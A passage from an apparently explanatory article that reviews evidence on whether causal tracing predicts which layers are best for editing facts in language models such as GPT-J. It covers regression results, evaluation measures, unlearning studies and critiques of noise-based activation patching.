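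| Fine-tuning, five layers | 0.775 | 0.055 | 0.777 | 0.002 | < 0.0001 |
| ROME, one layer | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 | 0.001 | < 0.0001 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 0.677 | 0.024 | 0.678 | 0.001 | 0.199 |

The edit layer leaves far more variance unexplained for the other three editors than for ROME: 24% for one-layer fine-tuning, 22.5% for five-layer fine-tuning and 32% for MEMIT. Yet tracing explained a smaller share of the remaining variance for these editors (about 1% for both kinds of fine-tuning and 0.3% for MEMIT) than for ROME (about 2%). This suggests that the small amount of variance left to explain was not the only reason tracing failed with ROME.

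ROME and MEMIT have the same rounded gain, but only ROME's is significant. MEMIT's scores vary much more within each layer, so the same gain is easier to get by chance. The calculation above gives an F of about 2 for MEMIT, close to the usual threshold for significance, and the reported p-value implies that the gain before rounding was somewhat less than 0.001.

For one-layer fine-tuning, the tracing effect explains 6.2% of the variance in rewrite scores by itself, but only another 0.2% once the edit layer is accounted for. Almost all of its predictive power therefore comes from tracing effects and rewrite scores both varying from layer to layer.

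Editing as many layers as the tracing window covers didn't make tracing a better predictor of edit success. Tracing added no more predictive power for five-layer fine-tuning than for the one-layer version, and no more for MEMIT than for ROME. These comparisons address a plausible objection to the ROME result, that tracing restores five layers while ROME changes one, so the two methods don't act on the same part of the network.

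Even a somewhat stronger relationship might not make tracing worthwhile, because tracing is slow. Hase and colleagues report that tracing the 652 facts took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 66 seconds per fact. Editing all of them at eight layers with one editor could take about eight hours, or roughly 44 seconds per fact. Someone who wanted the best of those layers for a particular fact could therefore find it faster by trying all eight than by tracing.

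### Repeats with another model, dataset and measure

Hase and colleagues repeated the standard task in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had found the matching averages. They edited 14 of its 48 layers, including layer 18, and kept the original tracing window of ten layers.

| Editor in GPT-2 XL | Edit layer only | Both | Gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.002 |
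| Fine-tuning, ten layers | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.002 |
| ROME | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.490 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

The ROME result for GPT-2 XL is more convincing than the one for GPT-J because the edit layer leaves 30% of the variance in scores unexplained, compared with 5% in GPT-J. Tracing had about six times as much variance to explain but still added only 0.001. The 2022 averages agreed well for this model and editor, but that agreement did not extend to individual facts. For MEMIT, the gain from tracing is larger than in GPT-J but is only about 1% of the variance that the edit layer leaves unexplained.

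Another repeat used ZsRE, a dataset for zero-shot relation extraction that contains natural questions instead of the unfinished sentences in CounterFact. GPT-J answered the questions without any examples, and ROME edited the answers. The edit layer alone had an R² of 0.795 and an average prediction error of 0.07, while the tracing effect alone had an R² of 0.042 and an average error of 0.25. The edit layer is therefore a far better predictor, but Hase and colleagues give no R² for the two combined on this dataset, so these results don't show how much tracing would add. Their separate plots for each layer are better evidence on that point, and Hase and colleagues describe the relationships there as near zero.

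Using the largest tracing effect over all tokens makes the editors more comparable, but it could understate the correlation for ROME, which edits at the last subject token, because the largest effect may be at a different token. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the ROME analysis using only the tracing effect at the last subject token and found no positive correlation at any layer they plotted.

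Widening the tracing window in GPT-J from five layers to ten, the width Meng and colleagues used, also made almost no difference. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of edit success and with another localization method, but they found a somewhat stronger link with one altered version of the editing task.

Several of these repeats aren't independent, because they reuse the same 652 facts and the same edits in GPT-J and change only how the analysis measures tracing or success. They rule out particular objections, such as a badly chosen window or token, but they can't show that the result holds for other facts or models. The GPT-2 XL and ZsRE experiments are better evidence that it does.

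### A relationship the regressions could miss

The regressions compare different facts at the same layer. Someone choosing where to edit needs to compare different layers for the same fact. These comparisons can disagree if some facts are harder to edit than others at every layer, as in this invented example:

| Fact | Tracing effect, layer 5 | Rewrite score, layer 5 | Tracing effect, layer 9 | Rewrite score, layer 9 |
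|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

For both facts, the layer with the larger tracing effect is also the better one to edit (layer 5 for A and layer 9 for B). But at each layer, A has the larger tracing effect and the lower rewrite score, so the correlation within each layer is negative. This could happen if the model stores some facts more strongly, and those facts produce larger tracing effects and are also harder to edit.

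None of the three regressions has a term for the individual fact. Adding one, or subtracting each fact's average from its tracing effects and rewrite scores, would separate comparisons between layers for the same fact from comparisons between facts. Without that step, the near-zero correlations don't strictly rule out that tracing could help choose between layers for a given fact.

This is unlikely to explain the results, however. The effect of stubborn facts would have to cancel out the useful relationship almost exactly at layer after layer, since a strong negative correlation would have raised R² just as a positive one would. The same near-cancellation would have to occur in both models and for four editors that change the weights in different ways. Also, ROME's average rewrite scores in GPT-J are above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so even a perfect method for choosing the layer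 could raise the score by only a few points over a fixed early or middle layer.

### The limits of the experiments

Hase and colleagues tested two models, GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They caution that the result may not hold for bigger models, whose behavior under prompting can change abruptly with size. The two models also have the same basic design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two very different networks would be.

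The facts tested are also simple. Both datasets consist of short English prompts about a fixed set of relations, such as where something is located, and the answer is usually a name or a few words. Hase and colleagues call this a basic form of factual knowledge and say that other forms may show different trends. For example, their experiments don't cover knowledge of procedures or facts that a model must infer from several others.

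The 2023 study also located and edited facts only in whole MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-J has thousands of hidden units, and a fact could depend on a small group of them that tracing the whole layer wouldn't identify. The result therefore applies to choosing an MLP layer by causal tracing, and methods that locate and edit individual units need to be tested separately.

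## What counts as a successful edit

The 2023 regressions mainly used the rewrite score, which measures only whether the edited prompt gets the new answer. ROME edits pass that test at almost every layer of GPT-J. If nearly every edit succeeds, even a good method for choosing layers can barely improve the score, so the near-zero correlations might reflect the measure rather than a failure of tracing. Other scores can vary more between layers, and newer papers propose stricter tests.

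### One failing layer

Although almost all layers of GPT-J work about equally well for ROME, the edit layer explains 94.7% of the variance in its rewrite scores. A rough calculation from the errors that Hase and colleagues published shows how the failure at layer 28, the last one, can account for this. The regression on the tracing effect alone has a root mean squared error of 0.315 and an R² of 0.016. Since R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the total variance,

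$$\text{total variance} = \frac{0.315^2}{1 - 0.016} = \frac{0.0992}{0.984} \approx 0.101$$

The layer-only regression, with an error of 0.073 and an R² of 0.947, gives the same total of 0.101. Differences between layers therefore account for about 0.095 of that total, or 94.7%.

Now suppose that one of *n* layers fails and all the others have the same average score, which is higher by a gap *g*. The variance between layers is then

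$$g^2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For this to equal 0.095, the gap has to be 0.93 with eight layers, or 0.98 if the regression also includes layer 6 as a ninth. Gaps that large require the failing layer to score close to 0 and the others close to 1. That fits ROME's reported averages, which are above 96% at every tested layer except the last. One failing layer can therefore produce all the variance that the edit layer explains.

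Layers other than 28 contribute almost none of the variance that the edit layer explains. Their averages all lie between 0.96 and 1, so the variance of those averages is at most 0.02², or 0.0004, while the variance between facts at the same layer is about 0.005. If that variance is similar at every layer, removing layer 28 would cut the share of variance that the edit layer explains from 95% to at most 7%.

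Hase and colleagues tuned the editing methods to keep rewrite scores at or below 99%, because the methods can easily exceed that, but the scores still clustered near the maximum.

### Scores with more room to vary

The paraphrase score is a harder test. CounterFact's paraphrases reword the prompt and put unrelated text in front of it, but they keep the subject's name unchanged. Hase and colleagues repeated their regressions with this score, the neighbourhood score, and an overall score that averages the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. The table gives the R² values for GPT-J on the standard task. The last column divides the gain by the variance that the edit layer leaves unexplained.

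| Score | Editor | Edit layer only | Gain from tracing | Gain as share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | ROME | 0.279 | 0.024 | 3.3% |
| Paraphrase | MEMIT | 0.246 | 0.023 | 3.1% |
| Paraphrase | Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.061 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Neighbourhood | ROME | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Neighbourhood | MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Neighbourhood | Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
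| Overall | ROME | 0.620 | 0.009 | 2.4% |
| Overall | MEMIT | 0.525 | 0.009 | 1.9% |
| Overall | Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.642 | 0.002 | 0.6% |

The edit layer leaves 72% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase score unexplained, compared with 5% for the rewrite score. Tracing explains a further 2.4% of the variance in the paraphrase score and 0.1% in the rewrite score, so the crowding of rewrite scores near the maximum did hide part of the relationship. The relationship is still weak, since a gain of 2.4% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative, between tracing effect and paraphrase score across facts edited at the same layer. For ROME's overall score, Hase and colleagues describe the relationship as somewhat negative at most edit layers, whereas choosing layers by tracing requires a positive one.

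How much the edit layer matters depends on the score. The layer explains more than half of the variance in the overall score, which includes the rewrite score, but only about 1% or less of the variance in the neighbourhood score, which measures spillover to similar subjects. Spillover depends almost entirely on something else, presumably the particular fact and its neighbours. Tracing doesn't predict it either. Even in Hase and colleagues' altered editing tasks, tracing never added more than 0.027 to the fraction of variance explained for the paraphrase score, or 0.020 for the neighbourhood and overall scores.

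### Damage to other knowledge of the subject

An edit can succeed on all three scores and still make the model describe the subject as a different kind of thing. For example, after an edit to an island's location, the model might describe the island as a university campus. Meng and colleagues called this essence drift, and Hase and colleagues built a rough automatic measure of it.

They prompted the unedited model with the subject's name followed by "is a" and collected five continuations, which tend to describe the subject's main properties. They then measured the model's perplexity on these texts before and after the edit. Perplexity rises as the probability that a model assigns to a text falls. The essence score is

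$$\text{essence score} = 1 - \frac{\text{rise in perplexity}}{5}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If perplexity rises from 6 to 8, the score is 0.6.

Later layers generally did better on the essence score, whereas earlier layers did better on most of the other measures. When Hase and colleagues included the essence score in the overall average, the average varied less across layers and its peak moved slightly towards the middle of the network.

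The advantage of late layers is partly trivial, because an edit that fails to change the answer, as ROME's edits at layer 28 do, is also unlikely to damage anything else. But the result shows that the best layer to edit depends on how much weight each goal gets. Someone who wants the new answer to appear however the prompt is worded would choose an earlier layer than someone who mainly wants to protect the model's other knowledge, and a single tracing curve can't match both choices. Hase and colleagues give no regression for the essence score, so it's unclear whether tracing would predict this kind of damage for individual facts.

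### Free generation and implied facts

Many editing papers check answers by teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks each prediction, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. Suppose an edit should change someone's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the edited model still starts its answer with "Illinois". The test counts one error and supplies "Massachusetts", and the model then predicts the rest correctly. If each word is one token, this failed edit scores three out of four.

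In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited models write until they stopped naturally and had another language model judge the answers. They used questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly. Six editors averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in conventional tests. GRACE and WISE, two editors that add new parameters to the model, scored only 1.2% and 21.6%, mainly because the edited models followed correct answers with false information. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

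ROME's success rate dropped less on CounterFact. Switching from the conventional test lowered its success on the edited prompt from 99.6% to 83.6% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 99.9% to 87.7% in Llama-3-8B. Its success on paraphrases was below 50% in both models even under the conventional test. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, the average success rate across editing methods fell to about 10%.

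Testing with free generation would probably not overturn the GPT-J result for the edited prompt. A rewrite score of 0.99 means the new answer almost certainly comes next, so most new failures would have to come in the text after it. Free generation could matter more for paraphrases and for editors that change the weights heavily. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure because editors that do well under teacher forcing often do much worse when generating freely after large weight changes.

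The scoring method can change which editor looks best. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared four editors in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the models the 2023 study used, making 16 edits at a time. On CounterFact in GPT-J, MEMIT came first with 86.6% when an edit only had to make the new answer more probable than the old one. When the new answer had to appear in 20 generated tokens, MEMIT scored 46.2% and fell behind both editors that put the new facts in the prompt.

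Searching generated text for the answer can produce false matches, especially in longer outputs, as Pohl and colleagues found when they checked 200 examples by hand. In one case, the prompt asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the search counted the answer as correct because the model later wrote that he was born in Rome. Hase and colleagues used a similar search over 36 tokens to decide which facts GPT-J knew, so some of their 652 facts may also be false matches, which would weaken any real correlation.

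An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If a model learns that Keir Starmer has replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, it should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. Pohl and colleagues report that GPT-J, using free generation, correctly answered 15.3% of such questions in the MQuAKE dataset after editing with MEMIT, up from 5.0% without any edit. Rewrite and paraphrase scores near 1 would therefore not show that the model can reason with the new fact. On RippleEdits, which tests both implied facts and knowledge that an edit should preserve, unedited GPT-J scored 54.3%, higher than after editing with any of the four editors.

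These tests compare editing methods, not layers, so they can't show whether tracing predicts success on implied facts. Tracing might predict this success better than it predicts the rewrite score, because repeating one answer requires less of the network than using a fact in several steps.

### What side-effect scores miss

Measures of side effects have problems too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined 2,000 questions that researchers use to check whether an edit has left unrelated facts unchanged. The dataset's answer agreed with the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer on only about a third of them. Even in that third, the model's answer matched the exact reference wording just 0.5% of the time, since an answer such as "MIT" doesn't match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Under teacher forcing, the model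 predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly for facts it hadn't learned, only slightly below the 40.6% for facts it had learned.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model with itself before and after the edit. As a baseline they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities *P* of all possible next tokens before the edit with the probabilities *Q* after it:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

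It is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

The neighbourhood score that Hase and colleagues used already compares the model before and after the edit, so it doesn't depend on a reference answer. But it measures only the change in the probability of the new, false answer. Suppose an edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow and, as a side effect, changes the model's answer for the Turkish Red Crescent from Ankara to Istanbul. With hypothetical probabilities, Ankara falls from 0.70 to 0.10, Istanbul rises from 0.10 to 0.70, and Glasgow stays at 0.02. The neighbourhood score is a perfect 1, while the KL divergence between the probabilities before and after the edit is 0.6 × ln 7, or about 1.17.

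The null result for the neighbourhood score is less convincing than the one for paraphrases, because a score that misses much of the damage can't correlate strongly with anything that predicts damage. Repeating the regression with a full before-and-after comparison would be a better test.

### Edits that are hard to undo

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether an edit holds when the question takes another form and whether further training can bring the old fact back. They argue that localization does help under these tests if it finds where the model looks a fact up. In their view, causal tracing and similar methods tend to pick the parts that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Editing those parts might block one route to the fact but leave it available through other routes.

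Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset lists 1,567 athletes and whether each plays football, baseball or basketball. To find the lookup layers for these facts, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The probes became accurate over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLP layers in those ranges.

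Probes don't suit CounterFact because its possible answers are too varied. For that dataset, the researchers first identified the components that act directly on the final answer, then looked for the MLP layers that affect the answer most through those components.

They compared this localization with causal tracing, attribution patching (a faster approximation of tracing), and several controls. For each, they fine-tuned only the chosen components, training the model to change or remove some facts while keeping other facts and its general language ability. The localized sets and the random controls had the same number of trainable weights.

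On the training prompts, the localizations worked about equally well for editing. This resembles the GPT-J result, where the rewrite score is nearly the same for early and middle layers. Differences appeared when the same question was asked as multiple choice. The table shows results from an experiment in which the model had to unlearn that basketball players play basketball, so lower numbers are better.

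| Components trained | Still correct, original prompt | Still correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Fact lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| No localization | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The results of attribution patching and fact lookup look identical on the original prompt but very different on multiple choice. Someone who tested only the original prompt would have concluded that the choice between them didn't matter. In another experiment, the model had to learn a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, training the lookup layers got the model to give the new sport more often than the other localizations did, by more than 40 percentage points. It also did best on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions.

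To test whether the edits had removed the old facts, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing.

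The evidence against causal tracing is strong, since training the whole network did much better than training the components identified by tracing. The evidence for fact lookup is weaker. Its advantage over no localization in the table is about nine percentage points, and in the retraining test, controls that trained the whole network, all MLP layers or random components were competitive with it. The retraining test showed little on CounterFact, because the model recovered no more than 7% with any of the localizations.

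The comparison also confounds the localization method with layer depth. The lookup layers for the sports facts are all early, close to the range that MEMIT edits by default in GPT-J (layers 3 to 8). Causal tracing mostly picked later MLP layers in Gemma-7B, though it included some lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B. The results might therefore show that edits to early MLP layers last longer than edits to late ones, regardless of how the layers were chosen. Testing a set of early MLP layers outside the lookup mechanism would separate these explanations, but testing random sets from the whole network doesn't control for depth.

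Guo and colleagues also tuned the learning rate only for causal tracing, fact lookup and no localization. They reused the causal tracing settings to edit random components, which may be one reason those edits failed to unlearn the fact even on the original prompt.

None of this contradicts the 2023 fact-level result. Guo and colleagues chose components for whole groups of facts, so they didn't test whether the best layer differs from one fact to the next. Their experiments do show that localization can look useless on one measure and useful on another.

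### Erasing facts from known weights

Nobody knows where a model really stores a fact, which is a problem for any test of localization. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They split the people into six groups, assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and let text about a group change only that group's weights. Ordinary text could change all the weights. They then used unlearning methods to try to remove the details about three groups while keeping those about the other three.

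Current methods stopped the models from giving the details but mostly missed the weights that held them, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient method the true location, it erased the details thoroughly, and the erasure resisted the attacks. This is better evidence that precise localization helps than the 2024 experiments provide, because the location doesn't depend on an interpretation of the network.

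It is less useful for choosing a layer. The chosen weights are spread at random over nearly the whole network, so no single layer holds a person's details. The separation is also artificial, since each group has weights that the other groups' text never changed. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may share many more weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that sharing affects unlearning. When the data and the unlearning algorithm were held fixed, models with less entangled knowledge lost less of what they should keep, with all three algorithms tested.

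Work on models that handle both images and text has started to combine tracing with other tests. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) accepts that tracing individual examples need not predict the best layer to edit, so it combines causal tracing with weight transplantation and an analysis of interference. It reports that the MLP layers chosen this way are important for selectively removing knowledge of particular people. Because the layers were chosen using all three methods, the result doesn't show that tracing alone would have found them.

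## Attempts to restore the link: altered tasks, concentrated facts and other localization methods

Facts might still be easiest to edit where the model stores them, even though the 2023 correlations did not show this. Tracing and editing might pose different tasks, facts might be spread over so many layers that an edit anywhere changes part of them, or causal tracing might be bad at finding facts. Hase and colleagues tested all three explanations. Later studies have tried other ways of finding facts, including two in which researchers chose the location themselves.

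### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Causal tracing adds noise to the subject and measures how far the correct answer recovers, while the standard editing task leaves the subject clean and makes the model give a false answer. To narrow this gap, Hase and colleagues designed four other tasks. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the correct answer is "Spain".

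| Task | Subject in the prompt | Target answer | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task | Clean | Sweden | Raise its probability |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | The model's answer when the subject is noised | Raise its probability |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Spain | Lower its probability |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Spain | Raise its probability |
| Fact Forcing | Noised | Spain | Raise its probability |

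Tracing Reversal makes the model answer the clean prompt as if the subject were noised, which is the opposite of what restoring activations does. Fact Erasure tests the intuition that knowing a fact's location is more useful for removing the fact than for adding a false one. Fact Amplification raises the probability of a known answer, which may start well below 1. Fact Forcing is the closest to tracing, because both start from a noised subject and try to bring "Spain" back, though Fact Forcing changes weights and tracing restores activations. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it has little practical use, but if the difference in tasks had hidden the link, the link should appear with Fact Forcing.

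They repeated the standard task's regressions for each task, using that task's own target to compute the rewrite score. The table shows how much adding the tracing effect raised R² in GPT-J, compared with a regression on the edit layer alone.

| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
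| Fact Erasure | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Across all 20 combinations, the edit layer alone explains 58.5% of the variance on average, while tracing never adds more than 3.2%.

The Fact Erasure results count especially against the idea that tracing finds the weights to change. Tracing added no measurable predictive power for ROME or MEMIT. For MEMIT, the edit layer already explained 92.5% of the variance, which left little for tracing to predict. But for one-layer fine-tuning, the edit layer left 36% unexplained, and tracing explained only another 0.3%. These scores measure whether the model stops giving the answer, not whether the fact is permanently removed. Guo and colleagues tested whether removal lasted, and got better results from editing the layers where the model looks facts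 up than from editing layers chosen by tracing.

Fact Forcing does show a link between tracing and edit success. With five-layer fine-tuning, adding the tracing effect to the edit layer as a predictor of rewrite score raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666. This gain of 0.032 is 8.7% of the variance that the edit layer leaves unexplained, compared with about 1% for the same editor on the standard task. It corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.3 between tracing effect and rewrite score among facts edited at the same layer. Hase and colleagues found a noticeable positive relationship at many layers, but they still conclude that it is better to ignore the tracing results, even for Fact Forcing, and always edit an early or middle layer.

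The link is also limited to certain settings. With the paraphrase score, tracing added only 0.002 for either kind of fine-tuning, well within the range of chance. In GPT-2 XL, the largest gain for Fact Forcing was about 0.02.

### Is the noised input responsible?

Hase and colleagues attribute the positive result to the noised input by ruling out two other explanations. They argue that the target answer can't be the cause, because the standard task, Tracing Reversal and Fact Amplification have different targets but similar results. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether the edit raises or lowers a probability, because Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification have similar results.

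The most direct comparison is between Fact Amplification and Fact Forcing, which have the same target and aim, except that Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject in the input. With fine-tuning, this noise roughly triples the gain from tracing, from 0.010 to 0.027 when editing one layer and from 0.011 to 0.032 when editing five.

However, the two tasks also had different fine-tuning settings. For Fact Forcing, each weight could change by up to 0.0001 over 50 training steps. For Fact Amplification, the limit was 0.00001, usually over 25 steps. Hase and colleagues sensibly tuned each task separately so that edits would succeed without too many side effects, but Fact Forcing's stronger edits could partly explain its larger gain. Running Fact Amplification with the Fact Forcing settings would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the settings.

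The argument also doesn't fit ROME. Its largest gain from tracing was 0.015, on Tracing Reversal, which uses a clean subject. On Fact Forcing, which uses a noised subject, the gain was only 0.003. So a noised input isn't enough to restore the link.

The fine-tuning result may arise because tracing and fine-tuning in Fact Forcing both measure how much a layer can influence the answer in a damaged run. Tracing measures how much the clean outputs of a few MLP layers can raise the probability of "Spain" when the name in the input is still noised. In Fact Forcing, fine-tuning has to change the weights of those layers so that they raise it under the same conditions. A layer with a lot of influence in one case should have a lot in the other, wherever the model stores the fact. This would explain the positive correlation without supporting the assumption that facts are best edited where they are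 stored. It would not explain why ROME and MEMIT show so little correlation.

### Facts with a narrow peak

Another explanation is that the model builds up a fact gradually over much of the network, so every edited layer holds some of it. This would explain why edits succeed throughout the network. If so, tracing should predict edit success better for facts that it locates in only a few layers.

Hase and colleagues counted a fact as concentrated if, besides the peak layer, no more than three layers had a tracing effect of at least half the maximum for that fact. This left 74 of the 652 facts. For ROME on the standard task, the edit layer alone predicted edit success on these facts with an R² of 0.927, compared with 0.02 for the tracing effect alone and 0.929 for the two together.

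Tracing therefore explained an additional 0.002 of the variance, and chance alone would account for about half of that. The regression used 592 rewrite scores (74 facts at eight layers). Even if the tracing effects were random numbers, adding eight slopes would on average explain 8/584 of the remaining variance. Since 7.3% of the variance remained, that is about 0.001 of the total.

The figure of 0.02 for tracing alone is more informative. The eight edit layers are mostly four layers apart, so for a typical concentrated fact only about one of them falls where the tracing effect is at least half of its maximum. If edits worked only there, most edits to these facts would have failed and the tracing effect would have been a good predictor of which ones succeeded, but it explained almost none of the variation in edit success. MEMIT and five-layer fine-tuning can cover a whole narrow peak at once,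 but they did not restore the link either. Across all tasks and editors, the largest gain in this subset was again 0.032, for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning.

The selection is flawed because restoring five layers at once limits how narrow a peak can be. If a single MLP layer in the middle of the network carried a fact entirely by itself, all five windows containing that layer would recover the answer about equally well. Four layers besides the peak would then exceed half of the maximum, one more than the criterion allows, so the test would exclude the fact. The criterion admits such facts only near the ends of the network, where fewer windows contain a given layer. The 74 facts may therefore include few of the most clearly localized facts. Some of the 74 may also have narrow peaks by accident, since the tracing effects of barely known facts are unstable.

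Tracing one layer at a time would avoid the problem with the windows, but Meng and colleagues used windows because single MLP layers usually have such small effects.

### What noise does to the rest of the network

The remaining explanation is that causal tracing itself is at fault. If it often identifies the wrong layers, that would explain why it fails to predict edit success, and a better method might succeed. Zhang and Nanda give reasons to take this seriously. They found that the middle-layer peak for facts almost disappears when causal tracing swaps in another subject instead of adding noise. They also looked inside a network to see what the noise disrupts.

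The researchers used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On ordinary sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as before and switched their attention to "John". When they added noise to the second "John", the heads divided their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

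Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean output of another group of heads, which normally direct the copying heads to the right name. This fully restored the model's preference for "Mary" after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The restored activations contained the same information in both cases, but the noise had apparently disrupted other inputs that the copying heads need.

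The same could happen with facts. Restoring an MLP output that carries a fact might have little effect because the later layers that should use it aren't working normally. The tracing effect would then be too small for some facts, for reasons unrelated to where the model stores them. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from a different task and a smaller model than the editing experiments.

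Whether noise corruption works also depends heavily on the noise level, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to this family of methods. But replacing the subject has its own limitation, which the guide illustrates with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between them reveals the parts of the network that handle Merkel differently from Biden, but misses any part that works the same way for both, such as one that makes the answer a country. Adding noise to the subject probably misses similar parts, since the words that express the relation stay intact. A layer that mainly processes "is located in" could therefore have a low tracing effect and still be a good place to change the answer.

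### Windows and probabilities

Tracing with a window of several layers can make a weak peak look strong. Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token and found a fairly weak peak at layer 15. Restoring neighbouring layers together gave a higher peak than adding up their separate effects, by a factor of 1.40 for three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten.

They suggest two reasons. Restoring several layers at once keeps corrupted information from passing through the layers in between. Several layers may also together perform a step of the computation that none of them can do alone. In both cases, the whole window produces the effect, but on the tracing curve it is plotted at the middle layer.

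Windows also spread the influence of one unusual layer over its neighbours. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so a window of five makes the effects of the first three layers large. Zhang and Nanda therefore disregard those effects. Many of the GPT-J facts in the 2023 study peak at layers 1 to 3. Some of these peaks could have the same cause, though Zhang and Nanda make the point only about GPT-2.

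The choice of measure can also change the localization results. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference instead of the probability of the correct answer. The logit difference is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and a wrong one, before they are converted to probabilities. The same change in this gap can change the probability by very different amounts. If there are only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one rises from 0.02 to 0.12 when the gap goes from −4 to −2, but from 0.50 to 0.88 when the gap goes from 0 to 2, an increase nearly four times as large.

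The choice of corruption method and metric affects even the results for token position, where the evidence for tracing is otherwise strongest. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the subject and measured probabilities, the effects at the last subject token, summed over all layers, were 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens. With logit differences, the ratio was 0.77. When they replaced the subject instead of adding noise, the ratios were 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences.

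### Setting activations to zero

Hase and colleagues repeated their comparison with a localization method that needs no noise. In representation zeroing, the model reads the clean prompt, but the researcher sets the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in a window of five layers and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The measure is the share of the answer's probability that this removes:

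$$\text{zeroing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{zeroed}}}{p_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the probability of "Spain" falls from 0.80 to 0.20 (invented figures), the zeroing effect is 0.75. Hase and colleagues compared these effects with the success of ROME edits in GPT-J and again found correlations near zero at every layer, for both the rewrite score and the overall score.

Zeroing and tracing can each detect layers that the other misses. If either of two layers can supply a fact without the other, restoring one brings the answer back, so tracing detects both. Zeroing one has no effect because the other still supplies the fact. If the model needs both layers, zeroing either one removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so zeroing detects layers that tracing misses. Neither method predicted edit success, so the failure doesn't depend on whether the layers can replace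 each other or are both needed.

The repeat addresses the objection that Gaussian noise was responsible for the 2023 result, but not the broader objection that the network was in an unnatural state. Later layers never receive an MLP output of exactly zero in normal use, and Zhang and Nanda extend their concern to all methods that delete activations. The repeat also kept the window of five and the measurement in probabilities. Hase and colleagues compared the zeroing results only with ROME edits on the standard task, where rewrite scores leave little variation to predict, so the near-zero correlations with the overall score are the better evidence.

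A repeat of the experiment that met all these objections would need to replace the subject with another real one, restore one layer at a time, measure logit differences and use the results to predict the paraphrase score for individual facts. It would also exclude facts whose correct answers the model predicts only weakly.

### How inaccurate would tracing have to be?

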